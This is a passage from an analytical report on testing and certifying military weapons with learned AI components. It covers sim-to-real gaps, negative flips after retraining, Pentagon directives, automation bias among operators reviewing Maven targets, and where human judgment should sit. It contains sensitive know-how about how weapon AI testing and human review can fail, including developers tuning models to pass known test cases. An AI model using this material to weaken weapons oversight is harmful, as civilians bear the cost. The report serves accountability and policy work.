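Aegis has similar problems. DOT&E's *Aegis Modernization Program* reports too little data to determine how effective the Baseline 9 series or the newer Baseline 10 is, although DOT&E has a classified assessment of one Baseline 9 version. The Navy expects to accredit its simulation test bed for Baseline 10 in fiscal 2028. Testers have got further with the destroyer Zumwalt. DOT&E reports that in May 2025 they finished simulation runs meant to predict how often the ship would defeat incoming missiles and aircraft in more scenarios than the live firings covered.

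### Do simulated results carry over to real sensors?

Simulation has an advantage for learned components because testers can run the actual network that will go into the weapon, with only its input being artificial. They can simulate as many diving jets or half-hidden ambulances as they like without endangering anyone. The Department of Defense therefore allows independent test sets for AI to contain real data, synthetic data or both, and expects programmes to use simulation for "infrequent and dangerous conditions". How useful the results are depends on how closely scores on simulated inputs match scores on real ones.

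Camus, Monteux and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models*, trained networks entirely on simulated radar images of ten military vehicles. The team, which included researchers from the French defence ministry, used 3D models available on the internet instead of tailoring them to the vehicles in the real images. Outside defence, *A Synthetic-Driven Vision System for Assembly Step Recognition* (2026) describes a detector for objects on an assembly task, also trained only on synthetic images. Both were tested on simulated and real images:

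| Measure | Simulated test images | Real test images |
|---|---|---|
| Radar: vehicles correctly named | 93.6% | 87% |
| Assembly: detections that were right (precision) | 99.5% | 97.4% |
| Assembly: objects found (recall) | 98.5% | 75.5% |

The simulated tests predicted real error rates poorly, although the results are impressive for networks that had never trained on a real image. The radar network made about twice as many errors on real images as on simulated ones, even though Camus and colleagues had distorted the simulated test images to imitate the gap between the two. The assembly detector missed 1.5 per cent of objects in simulation and 24.5 per cent in reality. Its precision fell by only two points, so a tester could not have applied the same correction to recall and precision.

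Accuracy also depended on the simulated scenery. When Camus and colleagues left out radar reflections between vehicle and ground, accuracy on real images was 78 per cent. It was 79 per cent with a perfectly flat ground and 82 to 86 per cent with various rough surfaces. They also report that an earlier method scored almost 95 per cent on real images after training on closely matched simulations, but 66 per cent in a slightly less favourable setup.

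Simulations of other sensors show the same weakness. *How Real is CARLAs Dynamic Vision Sensor* (2025) examines a simulated event camera, which records changes in brightness instead of whole pictures. Detectors trained only on its output did poorly on real traffic, and performance improved almost in proportion to the share of real data in training. *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection* (2026) attributes such gaps to differences in objects, weather and other conditions, sensors, backgrounds and the composition of scenes.

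These experiments mainly concern training, which differs somewhat from testing. A network trained on simulated images has an advantage on simulated tests because they resemble its training data. A network trained on real images might do worse in simulation than in reality, which would make the simulation too pessimistic. In both cases, testers have to run real trials to measure the difference between simulated and real performance before they can correct for it.

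Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, developed a way to do this for robot arms that pick up objects. They run some trials both in reality and in simulation, and many more in simulation alone. The estimate is then

average simulated score + average of (real score − simulated score) in the paired trials

If a robot succeeds in 90 per cent of all simulated runs, but its success rate on the paired trials is 8 percentage points lower in reality than in simulation, the estimate of its real success rate is 82 per cent. The method gives a valid confidence interval however poor the simulator is.

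With 60 paired trials and hundreds of extra simulations, the method saved 20 to 25 per cent of the real trials, or slightly more, when the correlation between simulated and real scores was about 0.6 to 0.7, and none when it was close to zero. Running more simulations could not narrow the interval beyond a limit set by the paired trials.

That floor is the main obstacle to proving by simulation that errors are rare. Suppose a learned recogniser made no wrong identifications in a million simulated flights, and simulation and reality agreed in all 60 paired trials. By the zero-failure rule, the two could still disagree in up to 4.9 per cent of cases, and some of those disagreements could be wrong identifications in real flights. To lower that limit to one in 1,000, testers would need 2,995 paired trials with no disagreement, which is as many real trials as they would have needed without a simulator.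 They could justify fewer only with independent evidence that the simulator reproduces whatever the network responds to, and for an image recogniser they often do not know what that is.

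## Does an approval remain valid after the model is retrained?

The fourth assumption behind certification is that crews use the tested version. Test results describe only that version, however many trials testers run. Since 2012, Directive 3000.09 has included a rule about later changes to a weapon, but the rule suits software with a readable structure. A retrained network can keep the same structure, score better on average, and still misidentify aircraft it used to identify correctly.

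### The rule on changes

In the 2012 text, the Department of Defense required programmes to run a regression test whenever they changed a system after initial operational testing, to ensure that the change had not degraded "critical safety features". A regression test repeats earlier tests to see whether anything that worked has broken. The test also had to identify new operating states and changes in the "state transition matrix", a table of how the system can move from one state to another.

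Take a simplified air defence battery whose state consists of its firing mode and the status of its launchers. The matrix shows who can cause each move:

| From | To semi-automatic, standby | To semi-automatic, ready | To automatic, standby | To automatic, ready | To launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-automatic, standby | – | Crew | Crew | Nobody | Nobody |
| Semi-automatic, ready | Crew | – | Nobody | Crew | Crew |
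| Automatic, standby | Crew | Nobody | – | Crew | Nobody |
| Automatic, ready | Nobody | Crew | Crew | – | Computer |

The computer can launch by itself only when the battery is automatic and ready. If an update also let it launch from automatic standby, a tester comparing the old and new tables would find the difference among 16 cells. According to Hawley, the order that led to the F/A-18 shootdown in 2003 moved batteries from automatic standby to automatic ready.

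The Department of Defense's current directive, *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), still mentions the matrix but no longer uses the term "regression test". Testers must use the "best-available DoD means and methods" and look for new operating states and "other relevant changes", which is broad enough to include retraining. But the 2012 version required testing of every new or revised operating state, while the current one leaves more to the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation. Testing now happens "as directed by" the director, whose office has been losing staff.

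### Same states, different targets

Suppose a contractor gives this battery a learned missile classifier and later retrains it. The classifier determines which aircraft set off the launch when the battery is automatic and ready. It does not determine which moves are possible, so retraining changes none of the 16 cells. A tester could correctly report no new operating states, even if the battery would now fire at a different set of aircraft.

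Listing the network's internal states instead, and comparing them before and after retraining, would not show whether the weapon had become more dangerous. A network with 300 neurons, the size of those in ACAS Xu, has up to 2^300 combinations of active and inactive neurons, or about 2 × 10^90, which is too many to list. Most of them also have no meaning that an engineer could state.

Changing a written threshold also leaves the matrix unchanged. But if an engineer lowers the missile rule's speed threshold from 1,000 to 900 metres per second, the only tracks whose labels can change are those between the two speeds that also meet the other conditions, so testers know which tracks to check. Code edits can have wider effects than programmers expect, as the partial clock correction at Dhahran did, but testers can at least start from the edit. Retraining can alter every weight, and for an image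 recogniser there is no comparable list of affected pictures.

### How an improvement breaks cases that worked

A model with two inputs is enough to show the mechanism. With speed in kilometres per second and descent angle in degrees, let the original classifier compute

*z* = 6 × speed + 0.04 × angle − 6

and convert *z* into a score between 0 and 1 as before. The software labels a track a missile if it scores at least 0.95. The enemy then introduces a slower missile that dives steeply, which the classifier misses. The developer adds recordings of it and retrains. Speed is now less useful for recognising missiles and angle is more useful, so the weights shift (all the figures are invented):

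*z* = 3 × speed + 0.15 × angle − 5

| Track | Speed (km/s) | Descent angle | Old score | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast missile | 1.5 | 45° | 0.992 | 0.998 |
| Slow missile | 0.5 | 60° | 0.35 | 0.996 |
| Friendly jet, diving to land | 0.3 | 50° | 0.10 | 0.97 |

The retrained classifier now identifies the slow missiles correctly, as the developer wanted, but it also labels the jet a missile. If the test set contains 100 of the slow missiles and one such jet, errors fall from 100 to one, and the update looks like a great success.

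Researchers call a newly broken case a negative flip. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) defines the negative flip rate as the share of all test cases that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. Suppose testers run two versions of a recogniser on the same 10,000 pictures:

| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Old version right** | 9,300 | 200 |
| **Old version wrong** | 300 | 200 |

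Accuracy rises from 95 to 96 per cent, but the negative flip rate is 2 per cent, so half of the new version's 400 errors are on pictures that the old version classified correctly. The negative flip rate cannot be calculated from the two accuracy figures alone, because they are compatible with any rate from zero to 4 per cent.

The design in *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* (2023) is the closest match to a routine weapons update. It first adapts a model to the available data, then adds new data and adapts the original model again on the old and new data together. The second model performs better overall but has a high negative flip rate, meaning it gets many examples wrong that the first model got right. Keeping all the old examples in the training data is therefore not enough to preserve the old behaviour.

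According to *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025), negative flips are most likely when developers add new categories, as they would to recognise a new enemy vehicle. They can also affect cases that the old model classified with high confidence, so testers can't safely check only borderline pictures. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) describes another kind of reversal, in which the new model still labels the original picture correctly but an attacker can now make it misclassify the picture with a small alteration that did not work on the old model. An ordinary regression test would miss this unless testers also repeated the attacks.

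These are general studies of classifiers, and a flip rate measured on one model and dataset is a poor guide to another, so a weapons programme would have to measure its own. This is easy to do on a computer, and testers can list cases, such as ambulances or climbing airliners, that the model must still classify correctly after every update. But by the zero-failure rule, showing that flips are rarer than one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 independent cases. Developers who see the same cases before every release will also tend to adjust the model until it passes them, so testers need to keep some cases secret and replace them regularly.

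Frequent updates create a further problem. A version right at the permitted limit has a 5 per cent chance of passing a test of this size. If a contractor submitted 50 such versions and testers used fresh cases each time, the chance that at least one would pass is

1 − 0.95^50 ≈ 0.92

Most updates would presumably be better than that, but a level of confidence that is reasonable for a single approval may be too low for approvals granted every week.

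### Frozen models, updates and learning in the field

Developers can avoid these problems by freezing the model, which keeps its weights the same until the weapon leaves service. A technician can confirm with a digital fingerprint of the file that the crew has the approved version. The fourth assumption then holds completely. But the conditions in which the weapon is used can still change. If a frozen recogniser's accuracy collapses in a new town, its approval is as out of date as if somebody had altered the model.

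The usual alternative is for the manufacturer to retrain the model at its own facilities and send the new version to units. The model doesn't change between releases, so testers have a fixed version to examine, but testing can take longer than retraining. Suppose the manufacturer finishes a new version every week and testing takes three weeks. When testers approve version 1, version 4 is ready. The commander can use a tested model that is three weeks old or a current one that nobody has finished testing.

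A weapon could also keep learning in the field. If 100 drones left the factory with the same model and each learned from what it saw, there would soon be 100 different models, none of them the approved one. An enemy could influence the models by staging what the drones saw. Officials would have to approve the learning procedure and every model it might produce. The directive requires appropriate testing of "any further changes to the system", which is hard to reconcile with a weapon that changes itself during a mission.

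Manufacturers disclose too little to show how many weapons are in each group. No public example of a weapon that retrains itself in combat seems to be well documented, and updates from the manufacturer are the more practical way to respond to an enemy. In *Winning by the Rules*, a commentary in War on the Rocks, Wood and Hamilton (2026) write that Ukraine has shown that militaries can adapt software, platforms, electronic warfare and doctrine within days. This pace shows how quickly changes in an enemy's equipment and tactics can make a frozen model's training data obsolete. Ukrainian developers may not be retraining target recognisers that often, though, since a software change might only move a drone's radio link to another frequency.

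### Pentagon policy on faster updates

The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 calls for arrangements with AI vendors that let the department deploy their latest models within 30 days of public release, according to *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), a summary by the law firm Holland & Knight. (The "Department of War" is the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense.) The strategy also orders monthly reports on how fast the department's leading AI projects deploy their work.

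A 30-day limit that starts with public release makes sense for commercial language models. It would not normally apply to a missile's target recogniser, because no company releases one to the public. But it could affect planning software that uses a commercial model to suggest targets. The new model in that software would be more than a retrained version of the old one. It might have a different design and training data, and the military might know little about either. Thirty days is enough to rerun a large set of stored cases, but probably not to find out how officers' decisions change when they work with the new model.

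The strategy could also speed up retraining indirectly. The Department of War (2026) gave the military services 30 days to deliver catalogues of their data to its AI office, so that more of the data would be available for AI. More recent data from the field would help developers address failures caused by unfamiliar surroundings.

The Department of War's software policy, *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), follows the same approach. It tells developers to treat software as "never done" and tests as continuous activities, "not final gates". The instruction took effect on 8 September and covers everything from embedded systems to commercial software. For each AI capability, officials must define measurable benchmarks, verify before deployment that the software meets them, and keep monitoring them once the software is in use.

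Continuous testing is better than a single inspection for a component that keeps changing, and testers who run stored cases after every retraining would catch many negative flips. The instruction also calls for ways to roll software back to an earlier version, which would quickly fix a bad update once somebody notices it. But both measures depend on which benchmarks officials choose. If they choose average accuracy, the update that made the model mistake the diving jet for a missile would pass. Separate benchmarks for each kind of friendly and civilian object would be far more useful, but the instruction doesn't require them.

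President Trump's June memorandum, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), orders agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can "materially modify" an AI system the military depends on without the government's knowledge and approval. This is partly meant to stop vendors from disabling systems, but it would also prevent a contractor from quietly replacing the weights of an approved recogniser. The memorandum does not require the government to test a change before approving it. What counts as a material change is also open to dispute, as is the meaning of "substantially" in the directive.

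### Does retraining require a new legal review?

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the law of war, requires its parties to determine whether a "new weapon, means or method of warfare" would be prohibited in some or all circumstances. It does not specify how much a weapon must change to count as new. The United States is not a party, but Wood and Hamilton note that it has reviewed the legality of its weapons as a matter of policy since 1974. In 2023 the Department of Defense made its rule for autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons more explicit than the treaty by requiring legal reviews of their "modification" as well as their acquisition, but it did not set a minimum size for a modification.

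If retraining barely changes a recogniser's behaviour, a lawyer would have little to add. But the retrained version might mistake one ambulance in 50 for a tank, when the approved version mistook one in 500. The evidence that crews can direct the weapon at military targets would then be much weaker, even though the warhead, the sensor and the list of intended targets are the same. Lawyers therefore need the finished test results for each category of object before they can decide whether an update raises a legal question.

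Wood and Hamilton want to speed up reviews by placing legal and operational advisers inside defence companies, to advise at the company's discretion. Review would then run alongside development instead of starting at the end, when a defect may force engineers to rework every version built on it. Wood and Hamilton intend this to help with legal reviews, the directive's senior review and testing, and they accept that it is "no silver bullet".

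The proposal would probably help most with design decisions. An adviser could tell engineers early on that their training data contains no ambulances, or that the weapon has no way to break off an attack. It would help much less with retraining, because advice does not shorten testing, which Wood and Hamilton themselves say can take longer than building the next version. The military would also still need independent reviewers, because a company that expects an unwelcome answer does not have to ask, and an adviser who has spent a year improving a weapon should not decide whether it is lawful.

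### Change plans approved in advance

Medical regulators have dealt with a similar problem. In 2022 Congress authorised the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve a "predetermined change control plan" together with a medical device. In the plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, how it will develop and test them, and their benefits and risks. It can then make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan. For example, a company could retrain its tumour-detection software on scans from more hospitals and release the new version if it passed the agreed tests.

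A plan for the tank recogniser might allow the contractor to add pictures of the same vehicles from the same cameras, but not to add target types, lower the threshold for an alarm or extend the area of use. Each new version would have to pass a test on secret data. The test would limit, for every category, how many cases the new version could get wrong that the old one got right, and would allow no errors on a list of protected cases. If the new version failed, the old one would stay in service.

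This would probably not require a new directive. A modified weapon needs another senior review only if the changes fall outside "the scope of what was previously approved", so the reviewing officials could define that scope in the original approval. The contractor and the testers would then know in advance which changes were "substantial". Officials would also set the limits before a war, when they are under less pressure to accept a bad update. The services would have to adopt such plans for Patriot and Aegis through their own safety and testing approvals, because both systems are exempt from the senior review.

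The comparison with medicine has limits. A hospital can often confirm a diagnosis with a biopsy, but it may be impossible to inspect a burning vehicle behind enemy lines to see whether it was a tank. Unlike tumours, enemies also change their appearance to defeat the latest software, so a test set approved in January may not include the decoys in use by June. Testers would need newly labelled examples for each update, and collecting them could take longer than the new approval that the plan was supposed to avoid.

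A sensible plan would often exclude the most urgent updates. Commanders want a new version quickly when the enemy has introduced a new vehicle or fighting has moved to a different kind of terrain. A new vehicle requires a new category, the kind of change most likely to cause negative flips, and earlier test results are least reliable on new terrain. Advance approval suits updates that add more examples of known targets in known places. For a new target or a new theatre, officials should require new tests and a new decision, even if crews have to use the old version in the meantime.

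## Can operators exercise judgment over a learned system's targeting?

Officials who approve a weapon with imperfect software usually count on its operators to catch the software's mistakes. Patriot and Aegis crews sometimes failed to catch them, even though people had written the software's rules. A learned component makes the job harder, mainly because operators have less idea of when to doubt it. Experiments suggest that trained people are better at rejecting bad advice from an AI, but nobody seems to have published a measurement of how well military staff check AI-selected targets in a war.

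### What the directive asks of operators

The Department of Defense included interface rules in Directive 3000.09 so that operators could make "informed and appropriate decisions" about targets. For example, the controls should show which actions the operator has to take and which the system will take. On a Patriot battery in automatic mode, that could mean a warning that returning a launcher to ready will let the computer fire. The armed services must also certify that operators are trained to exercise appropriate judgment. They must review that training periodically, so that crews and commanders understand the limits of the system's autonomy in realistic conditions.

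A learned component can comply with the interface rules and still mislead its operator. The rules call for feedback on the system's status, which would have helped the Gettysburg's crew, who did not know their IFF was down. But a network that mistakes an ambulance for a tank in an unfamiliar town has not broken down, so a status display would show that everything is working. Clear procedures for switching the system off help only an operator who has a reason to use them. Instructors can teach crews only the limits that testers have already found.

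The directive's requirement for explainable technology was new in 2023. In his notes for CNAS, Paul Scharre linked it to the rise of deep neural networks, which often lack transparency. The requirement addresses the right problem, but it does not specify what an operator should be able to find out in the seconds before a shot.

### Deciding where to use a weapon and deciding what to hit

Under the directive, a commander can exercise human judgment by deciding where, when and against what kinds of target to use a weapon. Nobody has to approve the attack on each object the weapon finds.

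CNAS's *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021) describes two American weapons that illustrate when that is enough. CAPTOR, which the Navy fielded in 1979, was a mine anchored in deep water that listened for enemy submarines and released a torpedo at them. It was very unlikely to hit the wrong target because there was nothing civilian at that depth, the mine ignored surface ships, and friendly submarine crews knew where the minefields were.

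LOCAAS was a small flying weapon that could search 62 square miles for missile launchers. Its tests went well, but Pentagon leaders never fielded it because they thought the risk of unintended engagements was too high, especially on longer searches or over larger areas.

A commander using CAPTOR could rely on its location to keep the wrong targets away. A LOCAAS commander would have had to predict what the weapon would come across in 62 square miles and how it would react to each object. Someone who approves each target needs to predict less but must be able to see the target properly.

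### What it takes to catch an error

An operator can catch a machine's error only with some information that does not come from the machine, enough time to use it, a sense of when the machine is likely to be wrong, and the authority to refuse. The table compares the invented missile rule with a learned tank recogniser:

| What the operator needs | Written missile rule | Learned tank recogniser |
|---|---|---|
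| Independent information | IFF replies, data links, radio calls | The video itself, if the screen shows it clearly enough |
| Time | Often seconds | Depends on how many detections need checking |
| A sense of when the machine fails | Readable criteria, such as a steep descent | Test results, possibly from other places |
| Authority to refuse | Depends on orders and training | Depends on orders and training |

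The learned component mainly removes the third of these. An instructor who knew Patriot's criteria could have told crews to be suspicious of "missiles" that appeared on the approach to an air base. Nobody can give a similar warning about a recogniser until tests reveal a weakness, and when it is used in a new town, it may not have been tested there.

The operator may have better independent information than a Patriot crew did. The crew saw a symbol, whereas an operator checking a tank recogniser can look at the video and see a red cross on the vehicle. This advantage disappears if the picture is blurred or the operator relies on the same records as the software. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) says that targeting staff work with data that may be incomplete, outdated or badly maintained. If a shared database still lists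 a school as a barracks, an operator who checks the software's suggestion against it will find no discrepancy.

A learned component can produce many more targets to check without shortening the time needed to check each one. It leaves everyone's authority intact, but an officer who has to clear hundreds of targets in a shift may be reluctant to use that authority.

### When a score of 90 per cent is wrong

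Designers could display the model's score to show operators when to be careful. This works if the score is calibrated, meaning that it matches the share of cases in which the model is right. Of 100 vehicles that a calibrated recogniser labels as tanks with a score of 0.9, about 90 should be tanks.

But calibration, like the share of alarms that are right, depends on the mix of objects. Suppose developers calibrated the recogniser on equal numbers of tanks and other vehicles. A score of 0.9 then means odds of nine to one that the vehicle is a tank. If the army takes the recogniser to a town with 30 other vehicles for every tank, and each type looks just as it did in the test pictures, the odds become

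9 × (1/30) = 0.3

share that are tanks = 0.3 / 1.3 ≈ 0.23

Now suppose that dust in a second town makes lorries look more like tanks, so that even with equal numbers only half the vehicles scoring 0.9 would be tanks. With 30 other vehicles for every tank, the share falls to one in 31:

| Place | Score on the screen | Vehicles with that score that are tanks |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' test set | 0.9 | 90% |
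| First town | 0.9 | 23% |
| Dusty town | 0.9 | 3% |

Engineers could correct the score for the first town if they knew the ratio of tanks to other vehicles there. For the second town, they would also need labelled pictures of vehicles in the dust. The operator sees the same score of 0.9 in all three places, including where it is most misleading and a warning is most needed.

Explanations of the model's output have a similar weakness. A tool might highlight the part of an ambulance that the network treated as a turret, which could make the mistake look well reasoned. Anthony Pfaff, who directs the Army War College's Strategic Studies Institute, is more hopeful. *A Human-Centric Framework* (Deveraux, 2026), a monograph from the institute, quotes his view that explainable AI helps people judge a model's accuracy and risk.

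Explanations of a network's reasoning may help engineers who have time to study them. The research is less encouraging for operators. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites findings that explanations which are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, particularly among people who know little about AI. The most effective designs get users to check the output independently. A second camera angle would probably help an operator more than a description of the network's reasoning.

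### Experiments on following an AI's advice

In the largest experiment on a military task, Horowitz and Kahn (2023, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*) asked 9,000 adult members of the public in nine countries to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by their shape. After five practice rounds with feedback, participants had seven or ten seconds to identify each of ten partly hidden aircraft. In most rounds, an AI or a human analyst then recommended an answer, which was right or wrong at random, and participants could change their answer.

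People with the least background in AI had a 20 per cent chance of switching their answer after the AI's advice, compared with 25 per cent for people with some background and 16 per cent for those with the most. A little knowledge of AI may therefore make people too willing to follow it. But a switch can also correct a mistake, so the switching rate is only a rough measure of automation bias. Participants had good reason to want advice, because they averaged only 2.65 correct answers in the five practice rounds, hardly better than guessing between two options.

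Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 participants from the earlier survey who were no older than 25 and had been to university. For the main comparison they used only the easier rounds, in which people could check the AI's answer against a guide:

| | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 52% | 77% |
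| Switched to a wrong AI answer, share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Switched to a wrong AI answer, estimated share of rounds in which the AI was wrong | 18.2% | 8.3% |

The third row is more useful for certification because it estimates how often people accept the machine's errors, and it adjusts for differences such as age, sex and practice scores. The cadets did much better than the public. Their training may be the reason, but the experiment cannot prove it. The cadets had volunteered, were future officers rather than experienced operators, and took the survey three years after the public did.

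Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of the easier rounds. The AI was right in only about half of those rounds, so participants rejected its advice in nearly 90 per cent of the rounds in which it was right. Many of them had probably already given the correct answer and had no reason to switch, so the figure probably overstates how much they distrusted the AI.

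Cadets switched in 8.5 per cent of rounds when the survey described the adviser, human or AI, as extensively tested, and in 4.6 per cent when it described the adviser as still in testing. Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign of well-calibrated trust, but the "extensively tested" adviser was no more likely to be right in the experiment. Certification could likewise make a weapon's crew less likely to doubt its recogniser, even in a place where nobody had tested it.

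The experiment probably understates the problem in some respects. Participants had to give their own answer before they saw the AI's, which forced them to look at the aircraft, whereas operators can confirm a target that software has boxed without first making their own identification. The AI was also wrong half the time, while Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review which found that people make more of these errors with consistently accurate automation. If a recogniser is right 99 times in 100, operators may barely check the one case it gets wrong. The experiment also did not test whether people notice a target that the AI fails to point out.

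Experts may be less prone to automation bias when doing their own jobs. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. In several of the nine, the participants were online workers paid to do tasks in which they had no stake or expertise, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Where domain experts did realistic tasks, the evidence of bias was much weaker or absent. This evidence does not show how experts perform when they are tired and have a thousand targets to review.

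### What is known about Maven

The best-documented targeting software is the Maven Smart System, which grew out of Project Maven. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* explains how it works. The software puts a yellow box around each possible target in a drone or satellite picture. A user can check the label, compare the available aircraft or missiles by distance, fuel and time to strike, and order the attack, all on one screen. According to the Pentagon's AI chief, staff used to move detections by hand between eight or nine systems. The transfers were slow, but each may have given someone a chance to notice a mistake.

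Maven makes targeting much faster. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, a targeting cell of about 20 people using Maven matched one from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000. Maven also supported the strikes on the first day of the war with Iran, according to CSIS. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports that US forces struck more than 13,000 targets over the first 38 days, or about 340 a day.

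No official figure shows how long anyone spent reviewing these targets. The journalist Katrina Manson, whose account GZERO Media (2026) summarises, says that Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before it included large language models and 5,000 afterwards. If a hypothetical team of ten people were on duty around the clock and reviewed every target, each target would get 14.4 minutes of one person's time at the lower rate and 2.9 minutes at the higher one. However, forces do not attack every target the software processes, and staff may have prepared many of the first day's targets long before the war.

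Manson also describes an Army targeter who was sceptical at first but later found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" with little idea of why the software had flagged each target. This is one person's experience, but it is what automation bias would look like. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the Middle East, gave the official position in a statement broadcast by Democracy Now!, saying that humans will always make the final decisions on what to shoot, while AI can turn processes that took hours or days into seconds. Both accounts could be true, since a person who clicks "accept" has made the final decision even without knowing much about why the target was flagged.

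Kahn and colleagues think early reports were likely wrong to say that Israeli officers had only seconds to check targets suggested by a system called Lavender. They attribute the system's use to the level of confidence that commanders had chosen to accept.

Published accuracy figures are old. Tech Brew reports that in US military testing as of 2024, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time and human analysts about 84 per cent. Suppose that 40 of 100 labels are wrong and that a reviewer who examines each image independently catches 84 per cent of the errors. About six wrong labels would get through, or about 23 if the reviewer accepted half the labels without looking. The real numbers could be better or worse, because Maven has improved since then and because images that the software mislabels may also be harder for people to identify.

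CSIS concludes that Maven can speed up targeting without any loss of rigour or judgment, because people can validate the AI's labels. But this shows only that reviewers have a chance to catch errors. The Pentagon would have to publish how many wrong labels they caught to support the conclusion.

The Pentagon may not have the records to check whether reviewers catch a targeting system's errors. In February 2024 a US official said that Maven's computer vision had helped identify targets for air strikes in Iraq. According to Airwars, which investigates civilian harm, the Pentagon later admitted one civilian casualty, whom Airwars identified as a 20-year-old student. Tech Policy Press' *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It* reports that the department, when pressed about reports of AI-enabled strikes in Iraq that year, said it was not possible to determine whether AI had been used.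 If so, nobody can say whether the software made an error or a reviewer missed one.

The Arms Control Association reports that some critics blame overreliance on AI for targeting errors and unnecessary civilian deaths in Iran, while the White House maintained that all the targets were legitimate. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, interviewed about the institute's *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain*, argues that people tend to accept an algorithm's recommendations without corroborating them. Witnesses at the September hearing that Oliverio covered told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control. The experiments make these concerns reasonable, but the public evidence does not establish that any particular strike went wrong because a reviewer approved an AI's suggestion too quickly.

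In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a revised targeting doctrine that opens the way for AI to play a larger part in designating targets, according to Amoussou (2026), *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire*, which reports on internal documents seen by Bloomberg. The House's defence bill would require the Pentagon to write or revise guidelines for software that recommends targets or engagements, according to *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* in Air & Space Forces Magazine. Whether the guidelines helped would depend on whether they covered the reviewer's workload as well as the software.

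### Where should the human decision be?

Brennan Deveraux thinks the debate focuses too much on what an operator can do after activating a weapon. People design the weapon, give it a mission and decide when and where to use it, so in his view they are always in control. He wants the Pentagon to set rules for those earlier decisions. The people who plan or order an attack would need special training and certification. Commanders would complete a checklist of restrictions for each mission, and the military would investigate unintended engagements and share the lessons, as it does with aviation accidents. A lawful plan by a trained staff would then count as enough judgment to launch, as it does for other destructive munitions.

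Commanders already use weapons that they cannot call back, such as artillery shells. But a shell lands roughly where someone aimed it, whereas a weapon with a learned recogniser chooses among whatever it finds. (Deveraux treats defence against incoming missiles separately, as teamwork between people and machines, so his proposal does not settle the matter for Patriot and Aegis.)

Others want a person to make a meaningful decision about each attack, or at least to be able to stop the weapon at every step. DiNapoli argues in *The End of the Loop* (2026) that the Pentagon should adopt "meaningful human control" of AI. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) warns that automation bias and opaque models erode people's ability to apply the law, and that states may start to treat a probability as a legal assessment. The phrase "meaningful human control"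 does not resolve much by itself. British doctrine also uses it, according to The Cove, an Australian Army site, but there the control comes through "context-appropriate human involvement", which is about as flexible as the American wording.

Requiring a human decision on each attack would not guarantee good decisions. CNAS cites an analysis of the war in Afghanistan which found that misidentified targets accounted for about half of the civilian casualties US forces caused, and that people made most of those misidentifications. David Deptula, a retired Air Force general, told Task & Purpose that the critical distinction is whether AI supports or controls the chain of decisions behind an attack. That distinction is hard to maintain if a reviewer accepts nearly everything the software suggests.

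When a learned recogniser is used on land near civilians, the case for having a person decide on each attack is currently stronger than the case for Deveraux's approach. Deveraux's approach requires commanders to predict how the weapon will behave in a particular place, and testers often cannot give them that information, whereas a person reviewing each attack can at least look at the vehicle. Deveraux's approach makes more sense where commanders can keep everyone else out of the area, as with CAPTOR, or where a crew has only seconds to stop a missile.

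Deveraux's position would be stronger if commanders could use test results to predict a weapon's wrong engagements in a place where it had never been, and trials there confirmed their predictions. It would also be stronger if a reviewer caught few of the remaining errors.

The case for requiring human approval of each attack would be stronger if reviewers caught most errors under realistic pressure. Testers could hide known mistakes among the targets in an exercise, run it at the pace of the first day in Iran, and count how many mistakes and how many good targets the reviewers rejected. The test would have to include the staff, screens and workload as well as the model. Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) calls for this kind of evaluation. If reviewers approved most of the planted mistakes, requiring their approval would help assign blame for mistaken attacks more than it would protect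 people from them.

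## What other evidence could support approval, and is it being gathered?

Besides having a person check each attack, developers can make up for limited test results in other ways. They can restrict a learned component to a few kinds of target, put a simpler program between it and the launcher, make it refer unfamiliar objects to the crew, and keep checking it once it is in service. The Pentagon's test manual calls for most of these measures. But when auditors asked about ten of the department's AI projects, officials on three did not know whether anyone would monitor the software after deployment.

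### A classifier with narrow limits

Imagine a destroyer with a learned classifier that decides from radar data whether a track is an anti-ship missile. (All the figures for this ship are invented.) Engineers surround the classifier with hand-written rules. The computer can launch an interceptor only if the classifier labels the track a missile and the object is:

- moving faster than 250 metres per second
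- flying lower than 100 metres
- on course to pass within 500 metres of the ship
- inside a zone that the captain has declared, which reaches 20 kilometres from the ship and expires after 30 minutes.

An officer can stop any launch. After two launches the system holds its fire until the officer renews its authority.

If the measurements had been accurate, these rules would have excluded some aircraft lost in earlier incidents. Flight 655 was flying too high and too slowly to meet them, and the Tornado was flying too high.

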